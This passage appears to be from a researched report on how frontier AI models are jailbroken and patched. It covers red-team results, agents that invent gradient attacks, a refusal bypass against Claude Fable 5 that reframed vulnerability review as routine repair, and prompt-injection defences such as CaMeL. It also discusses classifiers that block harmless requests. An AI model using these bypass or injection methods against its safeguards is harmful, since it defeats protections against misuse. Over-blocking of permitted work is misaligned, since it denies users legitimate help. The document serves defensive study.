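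No random attack was universal for biology on any of the four models. The announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), claims that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every area tested. The full results contradict this. The $58 figure counts attacks that worked in only one area, and neither the random nor the expert-chosen attacks included a universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5. Although Grok 4.5 is weakly defended, it improved in biology, where the expert's attacks had included ten universal jailbreaks on its predecessor, Grok 4.3. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

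### How much can 1,000 failed attacks prove?

A test that finds no jailbreaks still puts a limit on how common they can be. Suppose a share p of all possible combinations would work against a model. The chance that 1,000 random combinations all fail is

(1 − p)^1000, or about e^(−1000p).

The chance that all 1,000 combinations fail is about 5 per cent when 1000p is 3, where p is the share of combinations that work. That makes p 0.3 per cent. If more than 0.3 per cent of combinations worked, a test of this size would have had a better than 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because after n failures in a row the upper limit on p is about 3/n.

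A limit of 0.3 per cent still allows up to 300,000 working jailbreaks among 100 million possible combinations. To lower the limit to 0.003 per cent, a developer would have to try 100,000 random attacks and find that all of them fail.

The limit is also looser for each individual strategy. Timm and colleagues divided the 1,000 attacks about evenly among 23 basic strategies for presenting a request, or about 43 attacks each. By the same rule, a strategy could work in up to about 7 per cent of its combinations and still have a fair chance of going unnoticed.

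The rule applies only to attacks drawn at random from the same set. It doesn't cover the 500 expert-chosen attacks, because one person picked them deliberately and another expert might have picked better ones. It also doesn't cover adaptive attacks, in which the attacker learns from the model's replies. Timm and colleagues left these out because searching against each live model would have cost too much, though they acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. Their test is static, but far more varied than most.

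The grading may also have missed some jailbreaks. Three automated judges scored each reply, and an attack counted only if all three agreed. When the team checked 600 replies by hand, they found that this procedure missed 23.6 per cent of real successes and counted 2.3 per cent of failures as successes. This made the 75 per cent threshold stricter than it appears. If the errors were spread evenly, an attack would have to work on about 98 per cent of requests to reach it. But the team also checked 200 replies from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, earlier models from the two better-defended companies, and found no successful jailbreaks, so the judges probably didn't overlook many successes against the strongest models.

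Timm and colleagues also used the rule of three to estimate that finding a universal jailbreak on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would cost more than $14,200. They calculated what a search would cost if working attacks were as common as the test results allow. Their formula gives an average, so a lucky attacker could spend less, although they describe the figure as a minimum. Someone using a different method might spend much less or much more.

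### Why two teams got different results on GPT-5.6

The UK institute's experts broke GPT-5.6 in every round, but none of FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks was a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in the family. Both results can be correct because the teams tested different versions with different access and methods.

The institute reported its jailbreaks before the launch so that OpenAI could reproduce them and change the safeguards. FAR.AI tested the public product in the week of 13 July, after those changes. Some attacks that had worked for the institute had presumably stopped working by then. The institute still expected further red-teaming to find similar jailbreaks, which suggests that its experts thought the changes fixed only particular attacks.

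The institute's testers could also see much more than a customer can, while FAR.AI had only the ordinary programming interface. OpenAI gave the institute's testers the exact wording of its safety policy and the written reasoning of the model that monitors conversations. They could also see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. That feedback let them work on the safeguards one at a time.

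The biggest difference in method was that the institute's experts could change their approach after each failure. FAR.AI fixed its attacks in advance and sent the same follow-up messages whatever the model answered. The institute also looked for jailbreaks that would keep working while a model used tools to complete long tasks, whereas FAR.AI scored written answers.

Nobody has tested the same attackers with and without the extra access, so it is hard to say which difference mattered most. A criminal without inside information would probably need longer than the institute's experts did. FAR.AI's result doesn't show how much longer, because its attackers never adapted.

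Most of the improvement in GPT-5.6 seems to have come from the layers around the model. On its own, Sol was about as hard to jailbreak as GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's tests. The company added classifiers that read the model's internal numbers and pause an answer for a second check if it may be harmful. It reports that Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier ones, but admits that they also get in the way of harmless users. Biology was again better protected than cyber, with the monitoring system catching 94.8 per cent of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6 per cent of the cyber cases in a set of difficult examples.

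OpenAI then worked on the model itself for GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September 2026. In OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent, so Astra let through about a fifth as many. This is a large gain for one layer, but if each attempt independently had an 8.5 per cent chance of success, at least one in ten attempts would still succeed 59 per cent of the time. OpenAI also says that internal and external testing found Astra significantly more robust than Sol, including over longer tasks. Refusal rates don't measure how many hours an expert would need to break the complete product.

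### Which side gains from more computing power?

Developers can use extra computing power to train larger models, train on more attacks, let a model reason for longer, or search for weaknesses. Attackers can also use extra computing power to search for weaknesses.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues studied the first two options in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), using models of many sizes on classification tasks. Without specific safety training, larger models were not consistently harder to attack. Adversarial training helped, and larger models needed fewer examples to become robust, but training them took more computation overall. Attack success rates rose smoothly as attackers used more computation, whether or not the model had received adversarial training.

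The balance between developers and attackers depends on how quickly the attacker's costs rise as the developer spends more. Suppose a developer spends D on adversarial training, and the attacker must spend an amount proportional to D^k to keep the same success rate. If k is 0.5, the developer has to spend four times as much to double the attacker's costs. If k is 2, doubling the developer's spending quadruples the attacker's costs. Howe and colleagues found that attackers had the advantage for every model they studied, but that larger models with adversarial training might eventually favour the defender. That forecast extends a trend from classification tasks to model sizes they hadn't tested, so it is much less certain than their finding about the models they studied.

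Longer reasoning gives a more encouraging result. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let two early OpenAI reasoning models do more computation before answering. For many kinds of attack, the success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, even though the researchers hadn't trained them on the attacks. There were important exceptions, and the researchers also found attacks on the reasoning itself, such as tricking a model into thinking less. The extra computation also costs money on every ordinary request unless the operator can tell which requests need it.

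Timm and colleagues likewise say that more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak. But differences in reasoning don't explain the gap on their leaderboard, because they first tested Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with a medium amount of reasoning, and Grok and Gemini with the highest amount available.

The developer can also use computing power to find jailbreaks before attackers do. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, measured on Nvidia's A100 chip, on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. That would take about 80 years on one chip. In early testing, the best attack let the model complete 10 per cent of the tasks in CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity problems, despite the safeguards. After OpenAI changed the safeguards, the model completed none under the same attack.

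Few attackers could pay for a search that large, so the developer has an advantage. But the drop to zero came from retesting a known attack, and the UK institute's experts kept finding other universal jailbreaks, often within hours. With the right information, a few people can evidently find weaknesses that a very large automated search missed or earlier patches left open.

OpenAI has since described another automated attacker, GPT-Red, which learns new strategies through self-play and is particularly good at prompt injection. Self-play also produced superhuman Go programs with serious blind spots, so a model that withstands GPT-Red still needs testing by attackers trained in other ways.

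### AI agents that invent attacks

Automation can also improve the search methods themselves. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave an AI agent more than 30 published gradient-based attack methods and asked it to devise better ones. In each round, the agent read the earlier results, wrote a new algorithm, tested it with a fixed amount of computation and used the result to plan the next one. Most of the experiments used Claude Opus 4.6 and ran for about 100 rounds.

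One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that checks whether text breaks a safety policy. An attacker wants it to label a harmful request as safe. The researchers let the agent develop its algorithms on one harmful request, then tested them on 40 others. The best earlier method succeeded on 47.5 per cent of these, while the agent's best algorithms from two separate runs succeeded on 75 and 80 per cent.

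The agent also developed algorithms for a task unrelated to safety, finding text that would make three small models produce random sequences of tokens. The researchers then used these algorithms for prompt injection against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist such attacks. The best one succeeded in all 50 test cases, compared with 82 per cent for the best earlier gradient method. MetaSecAlign was already weak against the evolutionary search that Nasr and colleagues used, so this result is better evidence about the improvement in gradient attacks than about the model's safety.

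The agents mostly combined and adjusted methods that people had already invented, and *Claudini* reports that new ideas were rare. Opus 4.6 did far worse when it started with only one method, even though it could search the internet for others. Its lowest loss on the random-token task was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the full library. This dependence on existing methods limits what the agents can discover for now, but combining those methods was enough to beat the best that researchers had published, with little human work.

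Developers can use such agents to test a defence before release. *Claudini* argues that every new defence should face at least this kind of test. Outside attackers can use the algorithms directly only on open-weight models, because the search needs the target's gradients.

Attackers might still make some progress against closed products. OpenAI describes one of the monitors protecting GPT-5.6 as similar to GPT-OSS-Safeguard, so an attacker could search for an attack on the open model and hope it transfers to the monitor. *Claudini* did not test this, and strings found by gradient search have often transferred poorly. The attack would also have to get past the other safeguards and leave the main model able to do the task.

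### How much ability survives a jailbreak?

A jailbreak that gets past every safeguard may still be of little use if the model then answers badly. Nikolić and colleagues named this loss of ability the "jailbreak tax" in 2025. In Anthropic's tests, some attacks that hide or scramble harmful content reduced a model's score on GPQA Diamond, a difficult multiple-choice science test, from 74 to 32 per cent. Random guessing would score 25 per cent. The loss varied greatly with the type of attack, and Anthropic warns that attackers could probably find new ones that preserve more of the model's ability.

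Classifiers can therefore protect people even when they fail to block an attack, if they force attackers to disguise the task so heavily that the model struggles to understand it. But this protection may shrink as models improve. Timm and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Zhu, Wang and colleagues, *Jailbroken frontier models retain their capabilities*, as evidence that jailbreaks don't reduce the performance of more capable models. OpenAI's own results on GPT-5.6 Sol are consistent with this. With blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0 per cent of CyberGym tasks under the best automated jailbreak, compared with 83.6 per cent without a jailbreak. The UK institute's jailbreaks also seemed to leave the model's cyber abilities intact.

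The reward for a successful jailbreak is rising as well. The UK institute built a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but a later OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, got in on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Its fastest run cost about $50. The institute tested a version without the public version's safeguards against cyberattacks, so the result doesn't show how hard the product is to jailbreak. But if both models' safeguards took equally long to defeat, an attacker would gain much more hacking ability by jailbreaking the newer one.

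## How long does a patch take in a deployed product, and what does it cost?

When a developer learns of a jailbreak, it has to reproduce the attack, judge how serious it is, choose a remedy, test it and release it. Reproducing an attack can take many attempts, because jailbreaks often work only some of the time. A prompt that works 30 per cent of the time, like those Hughes and colleagues sent repeatedly, has about a 6 per cent chance of failing eight times in a row. Testing the patch takes longer. By the rule of three, a tester needs about 300 failed attempts in a row to support a claim that the patch blocks at least 99 per cent of attempts.

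The time needed also depends on the remedy. The table compares four, with times from known cases where possible.

| Remedy | Time taken | What it stops | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter that matches patterns in text | Possibly hours, since it needs no training | Close copies of the recorded attack | Blocks harmless text that fits the pattern |
| Retrained classifier | Several weeks (Claude Fable 5's biology classifier) | The attack and some variants | More false positives if it is stricter |
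| Retrained model | Up to three months (KataGo in 2024) | The attack, even where no filter is running | The model may lose other skills |
| Withdrawal | Under five hours (Claude Fable 5) | All use of the hosted product | Every customer loses the product |

The figure for the biology classifier comes from Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic was making that classifier less strict, but making it stricter would take much the same work. Staff rewrote the classifier's constitution and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. They then generated new training data from the revised constitution, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still blocked dangerous requests.

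By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5. The two cases involve different companies and subjects, and Anthropic's revision was not an emergency, but they suggest that an expert can find a weakness much faster than a developer can carefully revise a classifier.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners for defensive security work. When Fable 5's classifiers blocked a risky request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead.

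Researchers at Amazon soon found a way around the safeguards. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, read their report at Anthropic's request and described it in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly known flaws, and new code in which they had planted flaws. It refused to review the code for security problems but complied when they presented the task as routine repair. They then manually turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified several flaws and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

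Amazon took its concerns to senior US officials on 11 June. One source told Politico that the government had asked for Amazon's opinion of the model, according to the Financial Express article *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives two different accounts of the next day. An official says the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat.

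At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The company now needed a licence to give either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Fable 5's users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

The government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Anthropic restored public access on 1 July, with a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also said the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine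 coding and debugging.

### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic argued from the start that the finding was minor. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company called the bypass narrow and said that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases across the industry. It later tested other models on the flaws described in Amazon's report, and several could identify them, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

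These tests show that the researchers obtained little that was new, but not how much an attacker could obtain in the same way. Amazon's researchers used known and planted flaws, but an attacker could try the bypass on code whose flaws only a model as capable as Mythos can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities of that kind, but the comparison with weaker models can't show what would happen on harder code.

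Anthropic also described the behaviour as routine defensive work, which fits the repairs better than the exploit code. Anthropic's guide to Fable 5's safeguards lists exploit development among the activities the classifiers should block.

Independent experts mostly took Anthropic's side. Moussouris wrote that defenders need a model that can repair code and write tests for the repairs, and that trying to block this would only weaken the model for defence. Dozens of security practitioners signed an open letter against the controls, and CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that they consider Mythos-class models "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. But Moussouris noted that her colleagues had not yet read Amazon's report, so their letter is good evidence of what other models can do but weaker evidence about this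 bypass.

### The government's reasons

According to Fortune (2026), officials thought the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, and Anthropic's point about other models did not persuade them. Lutnick's letter mentioned the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, Reuters reported (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, The Straits Times, 2026). Bloomberg reported that the letter didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary (*Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, The Straits Times).

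Some officials objected mainly to how Anthropic had responded. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had dismissed the risk and refused to fix the problem, according to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reported that a senior official also blamed the company's reaction to the concerns.

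Financial Express also relays a report that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the bypass. It is unclear what evidence officials had, and Anthropic said officials had never raised Chinese access with the company. Good evidence of such use would make the urgency easier to justify, because the government would have been responding to a real attacker.

The legal basis for the order is also uncertain. An expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power, which comes from a 2018 law on emerging technologies. Specialists doubted that export rules cover remote access, which is how customers normally use AI models. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who accepts that some models may need export restrictions, told CyberScoop that such decisions need a transparent process with clear rules. He also questioned whether hostility towards Anthropic had influenced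 this one. Earlier in 2026, the administration had put the company on a national security blacklist after it refused to allow certain military uses of its models.

### Time spent on the patch and time spent on the decision

The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, and customers could not use it for nearly 19. In that time Anthropic reviewed the report, tested other models, trained the classifier and negotiated with the government, which did its own testing. Anthropic has not said how long the classifier took, so the 18 days are an upper limit on the time from the order to a finished patch.

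At least some of the delay seems to have come from waiting for permission. The US organisations that regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June received a model with fewer safeguards than Fable 5, so their access presumably didn't depend on Fable 5's new classifier.

Withdrawing the model also limited the time attackers could have used the bypass to less than four days, from the release on 9 June until the evening of 12 June. After that, each day of work on the classifier kept customers without access for another day but gave attackers no extra time. If Anthropic had kept Fable 5 running until the new classifier was ready, customers would have kept their access, but attackers might have had about three weeks. The suspension was worthwhile only if the bypass was dangerous enough for those extra weeks to matter more than the lost access, which is why the dispute about severity was so important.

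The decision also affected other releases. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that on 26 June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Anthropic agreed to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, which could allow some testing to happen before release.

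### The safety margin

Fable 5's classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls these requests the "safety margin". The book club could similarly make its filter block every question about a novel's last chapter, although only a few of the answers would reveal the murderer. A member who then tricks the assistant into describing the weather in that chapter has got past the filter without learning who the murderer is.

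Anthropic classes a jailbreak as minor if it works only on requests in the margin or slightly beyond it. It distinguishes these from universal jailbreaks and from narrow harmful ones, which unlock a single dangerous behaviour. Anthropic considers the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by 30 June, including Amazon's, minor.

A wide margin gives the developer time to respond, because an attacker who gets slightly past the filter may still be far from anything dangerous. But a wide margin also blocks more harmless work. Anthropic's guide says the classifiers aren't meant to block secure coding or the repair of simple or already identified flaws. Amazon's technique looked very much like that work, so a classifier that blocks the technique will probably block some ordinary repairs too.

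Moussouris had warned that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed". The figure of over 99 per cent shows that Anthropic could block the technique, but she was right that this would make some defensive work harder. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she points out that routine coding and debugging are defenders' daily work. When the classifier flags a request, Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answers it instead. She expects the organisations that need help most to lose the most, because most of them will never qualify for Mythos.

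False positives can last for weeks. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked to avoid delaying the model by weeks or months. The revised biology classifier did not come out until 7 August, so people with harmless questions about laboratory results or symptoms got worse service for more than five weeks after Fable 5's return. In Anthropic's tests, the revised classifier reduced the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85 per cent. Professional researchers in fields such as virology and toxicology still had to use a weaker model after the update.

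### How a small rise in false positives adds up

Anthropic has not published how much its new cyber classifier increases false positives, so this example uses invented figures. Suppose a model receives 10 million coding requests a day, of which 100 are attacks. The old classifier blocks 90 per cent of attacks and 0.5 per cent of harmless requests. The new one blocks 99 per cent of attacks and 1 per cent of harmless requests.

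If π is the share of requests that are attacks, r the share of attacks blocked and f the share of harmless requests blocked, then the share of blocked requests that are really attacks is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

| Per day | Old classifier | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks blocked | 90 | 99 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Attacks among blocked requests | 1 in 557 | 1 in 1,011 |

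The new classifier stops nine more attacks a day and blocks 50,000 more harmless requests, or about 5,600 for each extra attack it stops. Blocking an extra half a percentage point of harmless requests has a large effect because almost all requests are harmless. Programmers who send many requests would notice the increase. If blocks happened independently, someone who sent 50 harmless requests a day would have a 39 per cent chance of at least one block that day, up from 22 per cent under the old classifier.

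The extra false positives could still be worth accepting. If each one wastes a minute, users lose about 93 hours for each extra attack the new classifier stops, and a serious cyberattack can easily do more damage than that. But if the attacker can get the same help from another model, blocking the request prevents very little harm. The case for the new classifier therefore depends on how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do.

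### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

Anthropic and its critics disagreed about what counts as a jailbreak even before the export controls. Shortly after Fable 5's release, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator published screenshots and claimed to have got past the model's restrictions. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic replied that some of the output had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest was general information from public sources. Both sides could agree that the model kept answering after first refusing and still disagree about whether this was a jailbreak.

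With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic has since been working on a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. In the draft that Anthropic published, assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
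- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

The assessors add the scores to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one before. They can't lower the result, but they can raise it, for example if the developer has no quick patch or if the jailbreak combines with another one. A jailbreak with no capability gain automatically gets CJS-0, however easy it is to use.

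Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021 would have scored highly for capability gain, assuming no other tool could find it then. It would score zero now because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it.

With a shared scale, companies and governments would have common terms, and developers would know which reports to handle first. Anthropic has promised to start work on temporary measures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class. It is also setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

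The scale wouldn't have settled the dispute over Fable 5 unless both sides had agreed on the capability gain. According to Anthropic, the gain was zero or close to it. If it was exactly zero, the finding would be CJS-0. If it was even one point, the other axes would count too, and the technique was fairly easy to use and soon became public. Someone would have to decide which existing tools to compare the model with, and whether to score what the researchers obtained or what an attacker might obtain on harder code. Developers who score jailbreaks of their own models also have a reason to choose a comparison that makes the gain look small, such as a rival's poorly protected model.

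### Patching from a single example

A developer can respond faster if a patch for one attack also stops similar ones. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a single example of an attack is enough to build such a patch. They used six jailbreak strategies against GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, each with a separate classifier that screened incoming requests. For each strategy, the defender saw one successful attack. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations of it that made other harmful requests, and the defender used these to build a patch.

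Peng and colleagues compared five kinds of patch. The best retrained the classifier on the imitations and on harmless requests. It reduced the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies by 99.6 per cent, a factor of more than 240. They also tested variants that the defender had not seen, such as the same trick with a different code for disguising the request. The patch reduced the success rate of these by 93.6 per cent, a factor of more than 15, though a much larger share of them still got through. Filters that matched patterns in the text reduced the success rate of the original strategies by a factor of more than 15, but did considerably worse on the variants.

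When the researchers retrained the classifier on the original examples alone, attacks of both kinds succeeded 12 per cent of the time on average. With the full set of imitations, this fell to about 1.3 per cent. The patch also blocked few additional harmless requests in a collection of real conversations. Peng and colleagues warn that this may be partly because the classifier was trained on similar conversations, so the patch could block more harmless requests from users whose requests look different.

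This was a static test, and Peng and colleagues say attackers who know about the method may be able to design attacks that exploit it. Anthropic's figure of over 99 per cent for Fable 5 is even narrower, covering only the specific technique in Amazon's report.

Rapid patching also depends on noticing the attack. Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can identify harmful answers after sending them to users, even if it can't do so in time to block them. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days partly to help it notice attacks, and says that the policy does real harm to its relationships with customers. It also launched a programme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks.

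Even a fast patch comes after the first successful attack. The delay matters less when an attacker needs many exchanges to do serious harm, because the developer may be able to step in before the attacker finishes. Peng and colleagues accept that rapid response may not be enough if one answer could cause a disaster.

### Why downloaded copies stay unpatched

Most of these remedies work only because the developer runs the model. The new classifier for Fable 5 is a separate system on servers that Anthropic controls or supplies, and customers can't switch it off. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can run it without any classifier. Releasing a retrained version doesn't replace copies already downloaded, and removing the old version from a website only prevents new downloads from that site. A company that offers an open-weight model as an online service can add and update its own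 filters, but these protect only that service.

The open letter about Fable 5 said open-source models could reproduce Amazon's findings. A government could have ordered websites to remove those models, but it couldn't have made every copy stop working within five hours, the way Anthropic did with Fable 5. Moussouris expects many foreign and open-weight models to match Fable 5 and Mythos within months. If she is right, patching a hosted model can keep a new ability from attackers only until they can download another model that has it.

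## Which defences do not depend on finding each weakness first?

Anthropic couldn't start work on its new cyber classifier until Amazon's researchers had found a way past the old one, but some defences don't depend on finding a weakness first. A developer can prove that certain changes to an input won't change the output, limit what a hijacked system can do, combine several different safeguards, or train a model that never learns the dangerous skill.

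### Proving that small changes make no difference

When an attack fails on an adversarially trained classifier, the developer can't tell whether the picture is safe or the attack was too weak. A certified defence settles this for a given picture by proving that no change below a stated size alters the classifier's answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out that size exactly for randomised smoothing, which was then the only certified defence that worked on full-sized photographs.

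Smoothing replaces a classifier's single answer with a vote. The program makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, classifies the copies, and returns the most common answer. Let s be the standard deviation of the noise, and p the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. If p is above a half, no change shorter than

R = s·Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result of the vote. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel, and Φ⁻¹ again converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With s = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is about 1.16.

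The proof works because changing the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how quickly the winning label's share of the votes can fall as the change grows. Cohen and colleagues showed that the worst case for the defender is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. For that classifier, a change of length r lowers the winning share from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/s). In the example, a change of length 0.8 lowers the share from 99 to 77 per cent, and a change of length 1.16 lowers it to 50 per cent.

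A certificate can also reveal a weakness that smoothing doesn't remove. The program that sorts cats from dogs had 10,000 weights of 0.1 or −0.1 and gave one picture of a dog a score of −4. Noise with s = 0.5 moves that score by about 5 either way, so 79 per cent of the noisy copies still count as dogs and R is only 0.4. The attack that changed every pixel by 0.01 has a length of 1, so it lies outside the radius and still works. To get larger radii, a developer needs a network that recognises pictures well through heavy noise, which usually means training it on noisy pictures.

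The program can't calculate p exactly, so it estimates a lower limit from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each picture and accepted a 0.1 per cent chance of a false certificate. Even if all the copies agree, a sample of that size can't certify a radius above about 3.8s, and a sample of 100 can't certify more than 1.5s. Certifying one photograph took 110 seconds, while classifying it with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds.

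The table gives their results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 possible labels. Certified accuracy is the share of photographs that the program labels correctly and certifies to at least the given radius.

| Radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Noise (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 57% | 37% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 57% | 19% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 44% | 12% | 1 |

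These changes are small. Within a radius of 1, an attacker can change 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each on the usual scale of 0 to 255, or every value in the photograph by less than one level. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 to 71 per cent by using a separate image model to remove the noise before classification.

A better classifier can raise p, but no formula could guarantee a larger R from p alone, because for any change longer than R, some classifier with the same p would give a different answer. Attackers can also make changes that are long by this measure but leave the picture easy to recognise, such as rotating it. Researchers have tried other kinds of noise to certify regions of other shapes, and *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes this work and a series of negative results about smoothing.

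### Why a sentence has no safe radius

To certify the book club's assistant, someone has to define which prompts count as close together. With pictures, a small enough change to the pixels almost never changes what a person sees, so the certified region contains only pictures that should get the same label. Counting changed words gives no such assurance for prompts. "Who is the murderer?" and "Who is not the murderer?" differ by one word but ask for opposite things. "Which character should the police arrest?" shares almost no words with the first question, but answering it would give away the same secret.

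A developer could still certify that adding 20 words or fewer to a forbidden request won't get it past a filter. That would guarantee protection against some of the strings that gradient searches produce, but it wouldn't cover someone who rephrases the whole request. A certificate against rephrasing would need an exact measure of distance in meaning, which nobody has.

### Agents that follow a plan fixed in advance

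Developers can get a different kind of guarantee against prompt injection by restricting an agent's actions, without having to recognise malicious text. Programmers already have a similar defence against SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. They can prevent it by sending the command and the data separately. But a language model receives instructions and data as a single sequence of tokens, and in December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that prompt injection might therefore never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is. It advised developers to limit the damage from a successful injection. OpenAI wrote the same month that prompt injection, like online scams, was unlikely ever to be completely solved.

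CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) keeps instructions separate from data by using a system outside the model. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a version of the "dual LLM" pattern proposed by the programmer Simon Willison.

1. A planning model, which sees the request but not the page, writes a short program that fetches the page, has it summarised and emails the result to Ann.
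2. A reading model, which has no tools, reads the page and writes the summary.
3. An interpreter runs the program. It records where each piece of data came from and checks every use of a tool against the operator's rules, such as a ban on sending private files to outside addresses.

If the page contains a hidden instruction to email the user's contacts to the baker, only the reading model processes it, and that model can't send anything. The program has no step for sending that email, however persuasive the instruction is.

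CaMeL doesn't stop an attacker from influencing the summary. The reading model may follow an instruction on the page to recommend the bakery, and Ann will then receive that recommendation. If the program takes an email address from the page, the attacker can choose that address too, and only the operator's rules can stop the message.

Debenedetti and colleagues reported that agents using CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test for agents, compared with 84 per cent without a defence. Peters-Gill and colleagues extended AgentDojo to groups of agents working together. Attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL and 0.2 per cent when every agent used it, even though the researchers set no rules about data.

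AgentDojo's own attacks are fixed, so a low attack success rate on it is weak evidence for most defences. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced these attacks with an adaptive search, in which a language model rewrites an injection and learns only whether each version worked. They tested ten defences. On an agent running on GPT-4o mini, the PIGuard filter blocked every fixed attack, but the search succeeded 28 per cent of the time. Of five defences that kept the success rate of the fixed attacks near zero on that agent, only Progent, which restricts the tools an agent may use, also kept the search's success rate near zero.

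These results fit the NCSC's advice. When attackers adapted, defences that limited an agent's actions generally held up better than those that tried to spot or discourage bad text. But Ma and colleagues also found that most of the ten defences either were insecure or made the agent much less useful.

### Where the guarantee for agents ends

CaMeL's guarantee applies to a single agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues got around it in a system of three. A user asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of some job applications over Slack, a workplace chat service. The coordinator had one agent to read the database and another to send messages, and all three used CaMeL. The researchers hid in the database an instruction to email the applicants' details to an outsider.

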